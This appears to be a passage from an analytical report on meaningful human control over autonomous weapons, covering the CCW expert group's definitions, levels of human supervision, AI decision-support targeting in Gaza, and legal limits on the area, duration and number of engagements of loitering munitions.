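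Even a specific group could be described by its characteristics, so the chair explained the phrase on the record a few hours before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, he understood it to mean a grouping that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not cover a class within which the system itself determines which objects to attack, and a weapon that searches for members of such a class remains autonomous. Only Türkiye spoke afterwards, and it did not dispute this explanation.

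A commander can choose a specific group of targets, or she can give a description that covers anything that fits it. She does the first if she sends three munitions at the three radars that a drone photographed that morning, and the second if she sends them after any radar of type X.

The chair's example is harder than it looks because a formation can change. Suppose a commander identifies a column of 12 tanks and launches munitions whose software divides the tanks among them. She has chosen the group, but not which tank each munition strikes. While the munitions are on their way, two tanks leave and an ambulance joins the column. If "the formation" means the 12 tanks she saw, the ambulance is not in the group. If it means whatever vehicles are in the column when the munitions arrive, she has chosen only a description, and the munitions may strike something she never saw. The chair's explanation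 supports the narrower reading, since the commander did not determine that the ambulance belonged to the group. But the munitions can be limited to that group only if they can distinguish the original tanks from vehicles that joined later.

The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. A munition that can search for any type X radar still has that capability when a commander sends it after one particular radar. Yet the subparagraph seems to exclude the munition from the definition in that attack, because she has determined the specific target. The most workable reading is that the same weapon can meet the definition in some attacks but not others. This suits a rule about how people use weapons, but makes it harder to decide before purchase which rules a weapon must meet.

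### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist who co-founded ICRAC, proposed a five-level scale of human supervisory control over weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version, which the table applies to the attack on the enemy's radars.

| Level | Who does what | The radar attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The commander studies the intelligence, chooses a radar and sends a missile at it |
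| 2 | A program suggests alternatives and a person chooses among them | Software lists five radars and she picks one |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | The munition finds a radar, sends back a picture and waits |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | The munition attacks unless an operator uses the abort link |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | The munition has no abort link |

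Their changes affect the last two levels. In Sharkey's own version, the person at level 4 has only a restricted time to veto the attack, which makes it clearer how little that person may be able to do.

On this scale, "selects" means selecting an individual target. The commander chooses the kind of target at every level, including level 5, so the scale gives a reason to reject the claim that a weapon is under human control because someone wrote its target profile. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise on similar grounds a Dutch proposal, the "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan a mission. They accept that this may work for targets whose location is known in advance, but consider it unhelpful for targets of opportunity, especially when the weapon loiters among civilians.

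The scale describes the procedure, not how well people carry it out. If the enemy jams the abort link, the munition goes from level 4 to level 5 mid-flight. An operator at level 3 who approves everything has no more effect on the outcome than one at level 5. The levels also don't account for the size of the search area or the length of the search. Two minutes at level 5 over empty desert may be safer than two hours at level 4 over a town.

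### Targets that software proposes

Levels 2 and 3 don't require an autonomous weapon. A program at headquarters may propose targets, an officer may approve one, and a pilot may then drop an ordinary bomb on it. In that case the program is a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person who formally decides. Sari distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by their lack of direct physical effects. They produce assessments and recommendations, and at least one human decision comes between these and any use of force.

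Systems that help select targets are already common. The American Project Maven uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images. Other tools match objects to profiles, check a proposed target against several sources or rank targets by priority. Sari finds automation at every stage of targeting, although no existing system automates the whole process. Some tools leave the choice of target to a person, while others may reduce that person's role to confirming what the software proposes.

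Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza is the best-known test of human control over target selection. One system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), reportedly combines telephone, image and location data to suggest targets to intelligence analysts. Sari, relying on press reports and other scholars, gives the example of checking that a flagged telephone number is at a particular address.

The most detailed claims concern another system, Lavender, which marked individual people. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that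 the person was a man, even though a sample had shown that the software was wrong in about one case in ten.

The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

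The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over the review, because the military can require an independent examination and officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The officers' testimony is anonymous, but they described work they said they had taken part in, while the military's reply mostly describes what its procedures require. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would be better evidence than either account.

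If the reported figures are right, the review left little room for human judgement. At the reported pace, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Being on the list did not mean that a strike followed, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

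By March 2026, there were also reports of AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in the fighting in Iran and the Gulf. These reports show that software played some part, but not who chose the targets. An officer may have picked each target and left only the guidance to software, or software may have proposed a long list that officers approved quickly. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out more generally that public information does not always show how far people were involved in individual attacks. It is therefore too early to cite the strikes on Iran as a case of either machines selecting targets or effective human control.

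### Is approval selection?

Selecting means choosing between alternatives. An officer who must approve or reject a proposed target has two alternatives, and so can control whether that target is attacked. But whoever or whatever compiles the list of proposed targets controls which ones the officer considers. If software examines 100 buildings and proposes ten, the officer can reject any of the ten but never sees the other 90.

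A veto may be enough to prevent wrongful strikes, because the harm comes from targets that should not be on the list. It is not enough when the law requires a comparison between targets. Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to select the one likely to endanger civilians least. An officer at level 3 cannot make that comparison because they see one proposal at a time, but an officer at level 2 can, provided the software hasn't already removed the safer alternatives.

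An officer also needs some basis for vetoing a target. Suppose software proposes 100 people, ten of whom are not militants, and an officer checks only that each person is a man. If all ten are men, the officer approves every mistake, having controlled only the sex of the people selected. An officer who has an hour and independent sources might catch most of the ten, although automation bias may lead even a careful reviewer to look for evidence that confirms the software's proposal. Approving a target therefore counts as selecting an individual to the extent that the approver could recognise a bad proposal and would reject it.

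A rule that covers only autonomous weapons does not address the difference between these two officers. It would apply to a munition that picks out a military radar in a defined, thinly populated area, but not to software that proposes thousands of people as targets whom officers approve in seconds, because a person formally intervenes before each strike. According to the reports, humans also contributed little to selecting each individual in Gaza, and the potential harm to civilians was much greater than from a single munition.

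The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that some people have argued that decision-support systems already fall within the expert group's mandate. They say the mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons, and that decision-support systems raise similar legal, ethical and humanitarian concerns.

The adopted definition might reach some of them. It refers to weapons and technological components "operating together", where earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk! points out that one sensor in a network may supply the data, a separate program analyse it, and a weapon elsewhere act on the result. Parts of such a network could count as components of an autonomous weapon just because they can contribute to an attack. But if a person must approve each target, the system as a whole still needs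 human intervention and so falls outside the definition. The definition would cover such a system only if nominal approval did not count as intervention, and states have not agreed on that reading.

If the aim is human control over the selection of targets, the rule should not be limited to autonomous weapons, because the same question arises whether the software that picks the targets is inside a munition or on a server at headquarters. The arguments for treating decision-support systems separately are reasons to draft the rule carefully. These systems range from programs that propose people to kill to maps that show where the hospitals are, and a rule for weapons would suit few of them. The officer who approves a strike also remains bound by all the rules of IHL.

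### Defensive weapons and different levels of control

A rule that a person must choose each individual target would ban weapons that few people object to. The Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS all fire at incoming missiles, rockets or shells without a person choosing each one. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this objection to the rule. They think most definitions of meaningful human control permit too much or too little because each applies one formula to every weapon and use.

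They propose a default and a set of exceptions. By default, people should exercise control at level 1 or 2. States could then agree on exceptions in the form of "if-then" rules, which would depend on what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works:

- Level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose at the planning stage, or in places such as deserts and the high seas if a person confirms that no civilians are present.
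- Level 4 may be enough for defending sites or vehicles with people in them.
- Level 5 is never enough.
- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons to require a higher level.

Under these rules, neither version of the commander's munition would be acceptable. It loiters in search of targets that nobody has chosen, so a person would have to select the radar as a target, or at least approve it if the munition were searching a desert with no civilians. The version with an abort link is at level 4 and the version without one at level 5. The proposal therefore rules out weapons like the Harpy that some states already have, but not shells or unguided bombs.

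The exception for defensive weapons is harder to justify. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede in a footnote that some of these weapons must respond faster than people can react, and suggest that such weapons may need special rules. If an operator has no time to use the veto, a single engagement at level 4 is no different from one at level 5, so the veto cannot be what makes the Phalanx acceptable.

A better explanation is that once people have chosen the kind of target, almost no important decision remains. An object that flies at a warship at the speed of a missile is very probably a missile, and the crew have no reason to spare one missile and shoot down another. This was not true in the Patriot shootings, because the system's criteria for a missile also fitted a friendly aircraft on its way home.

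On this explanation, different contexts need different levels of control because they differ in how much is left to decide after someone has chosen the kind of target. People may leave the choice of individual targets to a machine if they have good grounds to believe that everything matching the profile is a lawful target and that it makes no important difference which one the weapon strikes. A munition that homes in on radars over the open sea might meet both conditions. On land, restricting targets to objects that are military by nature would not be enough, because an air-defence radar beside a block of flats is still military by nature, but striking it could harm the residents.

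## Control over an attack and its effects

A munition can hit the radar its commander intended to hit and still kill people who live nearby. A rule on human control could therefore cover the whole attack, including its effects on people and objects near the target. People control an attack and its effects when they can foresee what the attack is likely to do and can shape it, or decide against it, so that the effects match their intention.

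### When an attack begins

The legal definition of an attack, in Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol, covers acts of violence in defence as well as offence. A crew defending their ship is therefore carrying out an attack when their gun fires at an incoming missile. The definition sets no limit on how long an attack may last or how many targets it may include. This seldom matters for a soldier with a rifle, who aims, fires and hits or misses within seconds. But the commander's radar-seeking munition may strike two hours after launch, and lawyers disagree about when her attack began.

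One view is that an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. On this view, the commander attacked nothing when she launched the munition, and if it had no abort link, no person was taking part when the attack began. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, dates the attack from activation instead. From then on, the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, including things its sensors have not yet detected. The report draws on a 1982 survey about mines, in which members of a society of military lawyers generally felt that an attack occurs as soon as a mine directly endangers someone.

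The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also treats an attack as beginning when the weapon is activated. The ICRC argues that people can make the legal assessments only before the weapon starts to select targets without them. It proposes counting one attack each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, whether the weapon fires at that target once or several times.

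Suppose the commander sends out a drone that carries four small missiles, and over two hours it destroys four radars in different places. This way of counting has the odd consequence that she began four attacks at launch, although nobody could have known then that there would be four.

### Why Article 36 chose individual attacks

The organisation Article 36 asked in 2013 for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" because the law requires human judgement about each attack. Roff and Moyes point out that Article 57 of the Protocol applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and infer that people must take precautions for each attack.

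Armed forces distinguish the strategic level, at which leaders decide how to fight the war, from the operational level of campaigns and the tactical level of particular engagements. Roff and Moyes place the attack at the tactical level. A general who orders the destruction of the enemy's air defences within a month does not control the strike on a particular radar just by giving that order, so someone closer to the strike has to judge it.

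Roff and Moyes also worry that the meaning of "attack" could broaden. If a weapon can strike widely separated objects over several days, a state might call the whole operation one attack and make one legal judgement about it. The commander would then know less and less about each place the weapon might strike, while still appearing to follow the rules. Roff and Moyes therefore think it is not enough to insist that autonomous weapons comply with IHL. They want to require human control so that the legal term does not expand with the technology.

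They list four key elements of such control:

- **Technology:** it is predictable, reliable and transparent, degrades gracefully when something breaks, and lets an operator find out why it acted as it did.
- **Information:** the user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- **Action:** a person acts while the information is still relevant, and there is a potential for timely intervention.
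- **Accountability:** people answer for the attack to a certain standard.

Accountability differs from the other elements because answering for an attack afterwards cannot change its effects. Roff and Moyes include accountability because people who expect to face consequences are likely to prepare more carefully.

All four elements are matters of degree. The organisation Article 36 says in its 2017 paper on weapon reviews that one element can also compensate for another. A weapon with a broad target profile might need tighter limits on area and time than a weapon with a narrow one. The organisation also says it is not asking for absolute control, since nobody who uses a weapon knows exactly what will happen.

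### From the law on attacks to control over effects

The ICRC arrives at a similar object by a more strictly legal route. At the expert group's session on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, it agreed with several states that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Together with the position paper, the argument runs as follows:

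1. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, and attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct in this way or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It also forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm.
2. Article 57 adds the duty to take precautions, including in the choice of weapon.
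3. People can obey these rules only if they can anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons.
4. Since the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, she must assess every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period, and allow for any change she can reasonably foresee.
5. She can do this only if the number of possible outcomes is small, so she must put strict limits on the weapon and on the environment in which it operates.

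None of these steps requires anyone to steer the weapon. A gun crew can anticipate, direct and limit the effects of a shell by choosing where to aim and what to load. The requirement therefore does not ban ordinary weapons, whereas ICRAC's minimum standards, read strictly, would have.

The requirement rules out some attacks. For example, the ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against a type of military troop carrier when the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. It takes the same view of activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off, which it compares to blind firing. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would likewise prohibit using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

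The fourth step is the most demanding, because of the word "every". If every possible strike had to be lawful, nobody could use an autonomous weapon, since any sensor sometimes makes mistakes. Singapore said at the September session that the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about the effects, and the ICRC itself refers to reasonably foreseeable changes. The requirement is therefore about risk, which a commander needs some way to estimate and reduce.

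### Limits on targets, area, time and number

The December 2025 draft lists four things that users can limit: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously. A simple calculation shows how the first three work. The expected number of wrongful strikes on civilian emitters is

E = d × A × p

Here d is the number of civilian emitters per square kilometre that match the target profile, A is the search area, and p is the chance that the munition strikes a given one of these emitters during its flight.

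The figures in this example are invented. If there are 0.02 matching civilian emitters per square kilometre, the commander's box of 100 square kilometres contains two on average. If each has a 5% chance of being struck in two hours, the expected number of wrongful strikes, E, is 0.02 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.1, or about one in every ten such missions.

Now suppose she uses a box of 5 km by 5 km, a quarter of the earlier area, and limits the flight to one hour. If the chance of a strike on each emitter halves along with the time, E is 0.02 × 25 × 0.025 = 0.0125, or one wrongful strike in 80 missions.

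A narrower target profile lowers d. If engineers add to the profile a second feature that three quarters of the matching civilian emitters lack, d drops to 0.005 and the risk in the original mission drops to 0.025. A broader profile has the opposite effect, as the organisation Article 36 observed. If the profile becomes four times as broad, it cancels the reduction in risk that the commander achieved by searching only a quarter of the area.

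The calculation assumes that p depends only on time. This is reasonable if the seeker covers the whole box at once, because the danger is then that a civilian emitter switches on during the flight. But if the seeker covers only a small patch at a time, a munition searching a quarter of the area for half the time would pass over each emitter about twice as many times as in the larger box. The chance of a strike on each emitter would rise to about 10%, and E would be 0.05, four times the figure above. A smaller box would then help mainly because the commander could check it more thoroughly or choose a place with fewer civilian emitters.

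The formula also leaves out strikes that hit a genuine enemy radar but cause too much harm nearby. To account for these strikes, the commander needs to know what surrounds each place where a radar might appear and how far the warhead's blast and fragments reach.

Limits on target type, area and duration reduce the expected harm, but the commander's estimate of that harm could be badly wrong. A cap on the number of engagements limits the worst case even then. Suppose a weather service installed 40 small radars in the permitted area last month and the intelligence staff missed them. A munition with a single warhead could make only one wrongful strike, but a drone with 12 missiles could make 12. If the drone must stop after two engagements until a person authorises more, it can make at most two wrongful strikes before then.

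The cap also gives people a chance to notice a mistake before the weapon repeats it, provided they can see what the first strikes hit. It does not limit how many people each strike kills, and it achieves very little if an officer renews the authorisation by reflex.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent for a numerical cap. It bans weapons that scatter small bombs but exempts some munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single target object, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself.

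By September 2026 the expert group's chair had removed the limit on the number of engagements from his suggested text. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway were among those who asked him to restore it. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the limit, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It called reauthorisation after a set number of engagements a very practical way to keep outcomes in line with the commander's intent. The limit also deserves its own mention because it depends less on good intelligence than the others do.

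### Military objectives by nature

The ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature". Under IHL, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or a military radar contributes by its nature, and a hill may contribute by its location. A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross contributes by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, and a hotel contributes by its use for as long as troops are staying there.

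The ICRC's reason is that an object's legal status should stay the same between activation and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Its shape, heat and speed may be the same on both journeys, so a target profile based on these features could match the bus on either one. A military radar, by contrast, remains a military objective even when its crew is away.

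Military objects are also easier to recognise than civilian objects put to military use. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine. But a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

It calls on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people altogether, because a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one who is about to shoulder it. Even states disagree about what some signals mean. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

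The December 2025 draft called on states to restrict use to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. The ICRC considers this an earlier version of its own restriction. The July 2026 draft report omitted the restriction, and the ICRC proposed restoring it. The restriction would rule out some attacks that existing law permits, such as one on lorries along a road that only the enemy's army uses. The ICRC accepts that its proposals go beyond existing IHL in places, which gives states that are satisfied with the existing law a reason to oppose them.

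The restriction on what people may use the weapon against would reduce the risk but not remove it. A civilian weather radar can still match the profile of a military one, so the 0.02 civilian emitters per square kilometre would remain at risk unless engineers also narrowed the profile. Even when the weapon correctly identifies a military object, such as an abandoned tank, destroying it may offer no military advantage.

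### Combining the measures

Boulanin and colleagues considered whether people should control the autonomous weapon as a whole, its critical functions, or the consequences of a specific attack. They chose the consequences, along with the use of the weapon in that attack. In their view, autonomy in the critical functions creates the problem, but what the weapon does depends mostly on how it interacts with its surroundings. They group the ways of controlling an attack and its consequences into three types. The table shows how each type applies to the radar attack.

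| Type of control | Examples | What the commander could do |
|---|---|---|
| Over the weapon's parameters of use | Limits on target type, area, time and effects; fail-safe mechanisms | Choose a narrow profile, a 25 km² box, a one-hour flight and a small warhead |
| Over the environment | Exclusion zones, barriers and warnings that keep civilians away | Pick a valley that its residents have left, and keep watch on the roads into it |
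| Through human–machine interaction | Supervision, the ability to intervene, training | Have a trained operator watch the video, with an abort link |

One type of control can partly make up for another. If the commander expects the enemy to jam the link, she can limit the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter flight. But Boulanin and colleagues do not think that human involvement at earlier stages can replace control at the point of use. An engineer who wrote a careful target profile three years ago could not have known the conditions in the valley where the weapon is now being used.

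At the 2019 workshop that led to the typology, some experts thought that more sophisticated weapons would one day need less control by their users during an attack. Others thought that IHL requires people to make the value judgements however good the technology becomes. In practice, both groups accepted all three types of control as a minimum, so states could agree on the measures without first settling what machines will be able to do.

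Supervision can take more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

The number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads they carry, plus one safety officer. A single munition with one payload would need three people, and ten such munitions would need 21. A force that bought autonomous weapons to save on personnel would probably not want to staff them at this rate, so it may rely more on the other two types of control.

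Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arranges similar measures into five parts according to how they depend on one another: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. "Weaponeering" is the military term for matching a weapon and its settings to a target. Awareness of the weapon and the situation informs weaponeering and context control. Awareness and context control make it possible to predict the effects, and all four contribute to accountability.

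This order helps explain how a single gap in knowledge can undermine an attack that looks well controlled. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: the user does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or knows too little about the environment. If the commander does not know that weather radars match her target profile, she will choose the wrong profile and the wrong box, and her estimate of 0.1 wrongful strikes will be unreliable. A prosecutor may then be unable to prove the knowledge or intent needed to convict her.

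### How large can one attack be?

A requirement to control each attack is meaningless if a state can call an operation of any size a single attack. Suppose the commander's superiors define the destruction of all enemy radars in a region of 10,000 square kilometres over 24 hours as one attack, and a general studies and approves the plan. If the chance of a strike on each civilian emitter rises in proportion to the time, to 60%, the earlier formula gives 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.6 = 120 wrongful strikes, assuming enough munitions. The general can say that a person controlled the attack, despite knowing nothing about most of the places where the munitions struck.

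Roff and Moyes would not allow a weapon to move from one attack to another unless a person orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. But they accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and they leave open how close together these must be and how long the attack may last. Their rule can't be combined with the ICRC's way of counting, which treats every engagement as a separate attack, because together they would forbid any autonomous weapon from engaging a second target without a new order. A ship's gun facing five incoming missiles, for example, would have to stop after the first and wait for an order.

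The ICRC avoids this result because it lets a user begin several attacks with one activation, as long as she has assessed them all. Her ability to assess them then limits the size of the operation. This is a better test than any definition of "attack", since a state can't pass it by calling a large operation a single attack. But it is less precise, because people will disagree about how much a commander must know about each place.

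The size of an attack also affects how much civilian harm the law permits. Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that they weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". For example, destroying six radars may open a corridor for aircraft even if destroying any one of them would achieve little. The ICRC accepts that a force attacking an air-defence system with loitering munitions may count that wider advantage when it assesses each strike. But it insists that an attack as a whole is an event with defined limits, and that the strikes must be related, for instance because their targets form a single system. Otherwise the force must justify each strike by that strike's own advantage.

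Article 51 contains one limit on the size of an attack. It treats a bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. This would prohibit bombarding a whole city as one objective because it contained four radars. The rule does not clearly apply to munitions that target each radar separately, and it does not cover open country.

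### Is anticipating the effects enough?

Estimating a mission's risk contributes to control only when the commander uses the estimate to choose a smaller box, a shorter flight or a different weapon, or to call off the mission. She must therefore be able to change the effects as well as foresee them, but she can do both before launch.

States disagree on whether the user must also be able to act on a new judgement after launch. The ICRC wants designs that let users monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time, but it would accept weapons without this feature if they have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup.

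It does not accept a weapon's design as an excuse for failing to take precautions. If an autonomous weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, or makes it impossible to warn civilians, the user must still consider which precautions would be feasible with another weapon. The rules on precautions may require her to use that weapon instead. This partly answers the worry that a commander could have fewer duties if her munition gave her less information, since she may have had another that would have given her more.

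The mobile radar that switches on beside a block of flats, ninety minutes after launch, shows what control over effects adds. If the commander had to control only the weapon, a working abort link and a set of limits might be enough. If she has to control the effects, she must consider the flats before launch, because anyone who knows that the radar is mobile and that there are flats in the box can foresee that the radar may end up beside them. She could draw the box to exclude the flats, program a no-strike zone around them, or use a warhead small enough to spare the residents. If she can do none of these and has no means of intervening, launching would be wrong, even if the radar never went near the flats.

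The commander cannot allow in advance for events that nobody could reasonably foresee. For example, residents might flee a fire and camp in the field where the radar stands. Only someone who sees them and can stop the munition can then prevent the harm. Such surprises are rare in a ten-minute flight over an area she has just checked, but they become more likely the longer the munition flies and the more people live below it. Limits set before launch are therefore a weaker substitute for intervention on long missions over inhabited land.

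### Requirements or options?

States also disagree about whether a commander has to use all the measures on the expert group's list. At the September session, Israel described them as practical tools that may help with compliance in specific circumstances, not as requirements for every situation. It wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". It argued that human judgement and control are possible means of supporting compliance with IHL, not a standalone rule of IHL. Canada also thought the measures should depend on the context, and did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

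The ICRC had argued against this view shortly before the two delegations spoke. It said that all the measures are required for autonomous weapons, even if the details vary from case to case. The measures set no maximum area or duration, and they reflect what armed forces already do with any weapon. The ICRC warned that the list is already a minimum and would become meaningless if states could treat it as optional.

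The calculation with the radar munition supports part of Canada's argument. Because a shorter flight can make up for a larger area, no single combination of limits is right for every mission. This justifies varying how tight each limit is, but not omitting one. If a commander does not limit a mission's area and duration, the munition's fuel capacity determines them.

The ICRC's position has a different weakness, which is that it sets no thresholds. Even a mandatory list of limits would exclude few missions, because a commander could comply by setting a search area the size of a province. The separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit does more to rule out such missions. A mandatory list would still be useful as a checklist, since a commander who has to set a number of engagements must at least think about how many wrongful strikes she is prepared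 to risk.

The chair's wording made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway praised. Pakistan preferred mandatory language but was willing to keep the chair's version to avoid reopening the argument. Under that wording, a state could send out a drone with 12 missiles and no limit on engagements and still claim to have followed the text.

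## Control over the use of force

A commander who sets limits on an attack relies on other people's work. Intelligence staff tell her which radars the enemy uses, a lawyer checks that she may attack them, and her superiors write the rules under which she may fire. A rule on human control could cover this whole process. People control the use of force when those who set objectives, choose targets, estimate harm, pick weapons and order strikes can together make the force used match their intentions and withhold it when it would not.

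### Two senses of the phrase

"Use of force" can mean a state's resort to force against another state, which the United Nations Charter generally forbids except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. It can also mean the violence that armed forces use during a conflict, which IHL governs. A prime minister who orders an invasion decides to use force in the first sense without choosing any targets, while a pilot who decides not to drop a bomb controls force only in the second sense.

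The Dutch Advisory Council on International Affairs and Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law treat the two senses separately in their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). One section covers the legal bases for force between states, and the next covers the legal regimes that govern how people use it.

Most texts on human control do not specify which sense they use, but it is usually the second. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) describes a proposed treaty obligation to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". The treaty would regulate weapons, not decisions to go to war. The American standard of human judgement "over the use of force" also concerns what commanders and operators do with weapons. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging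 Technologies* (2018) says this standard reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting.

Diplomats used the phrase in both senses at the CCW expert group's session in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh listed "the law governing the use of force" alongside state responsibility and human rights, which suggests the first sense. Norway and Armenia used the second sense when they spoke of the human role in the use of force while discussing how people operate autonomous weapons.

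The phrase also often appears alongside control over weapon systems. ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports broad agreement on keeping human control over "weapon systems and the use of force", as if the two went together. But a pilot may have full control of an aircraft and its bombs while other people decide what the bombs will hit.

### A strike on a compound

The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof described such a case in a 2018 post on an ICRC blog. For her research, she interviewed and talked with more than 50 practitioners and observed military exercises. In her example, an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

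Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package. It describes the compound, gives its coordinates and the points the bombs should hit, recommends the number and type of weapons, and includes a weather forecast. It also contains an estimate that harm to civilians will be low if the crew take certain measures to reduce it. The table shows who decided each part of the strike.

| Question | Who or what settled it | What the pilot could see or change |
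|---|---|---|
| Is the compound a lawful target? | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander | Could read the description but not check it |
| How much harm might civilians suffer? | Planning staff | Could apply the planned measures but not look for civilians |
| Which bombs, and where should they hit? | Planning staff | Loaded the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact |
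| When should the bombs fall? | A computer suggested the moment | Could press the release switch or hold back |
| Where do they go after release? | The bombs' guidance systems | Nothing |

When the risk to civilians is low, superiors often let the pilot release the bombs without asking for approval again in flight. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Afterwards, the pilot may be able to report only that the bombs hit, and others may have to determine the effects of the strike.

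Ekelhof sees arguments on both sides about whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. One could argue that pressing a switch when a computer suggests it is not an informed decision, or that it is, because the pilot anticipates the effect of a particular weapon on a known target. She thinks this may be the wrong question, and that people should ask how the military organisation can ensure control over its critical targeting decisions. On her account, control is spread across many individuals, and sometimes technologies, in different phases of the targeting process. Staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use, so a rule that covers only the operator and the weapon leaves out some of the most important decisions.

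Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. In the earlier post, though, she accepts that the concept could mark the threshold of acceptable conduct if people apply it to the whole distribution of control. She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of present practice could weaken existing law.

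Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public debates only whether the operator had control. The article also considers the roles of the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorised its use in that environment and allowed it to strike in remote areas. Some lawyers think the debate over autonomous weapons was wrong from the outset to focus on the weapon, because armed forces can control the effects of force through decisions made before, during and even after a weapon's use.

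The F-16 case is good evidence that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who controls the strike. A rule requiring pilots to see their targets would prohibit this attack, even though the planners may know the compound better than any pilot could from the air.

The F-16 example is less useful for understanding weapons that select their own targets. In that example, the legal check, the harm estimate and the coordinates all concerned the same compound. Nobody can know in advance which radar the commander's munition will find, and spreading control among more people does not help if none of them has considered the place it strikes.

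Ekelhof's example is also a planned strike on a fixed target. She points out that pilots sent against unexpected targets may receive only the information they need to attack, and may not know what type of target they are attacking. In other missions of this kind, the pilot may play a much larger part in complying with the law. Any rule about the process would have to work for these missions too.

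### The wider loop

In 2015, the Dutch councils proposed to judge human control by looking at the entire targeting process, which they called the "wider loop". They called the selection and engagement of a specific target the "narrow loop". Once someone activates a weapon like the Harpy, people are outside the narrow loop, but they have already taken part in the wider one.

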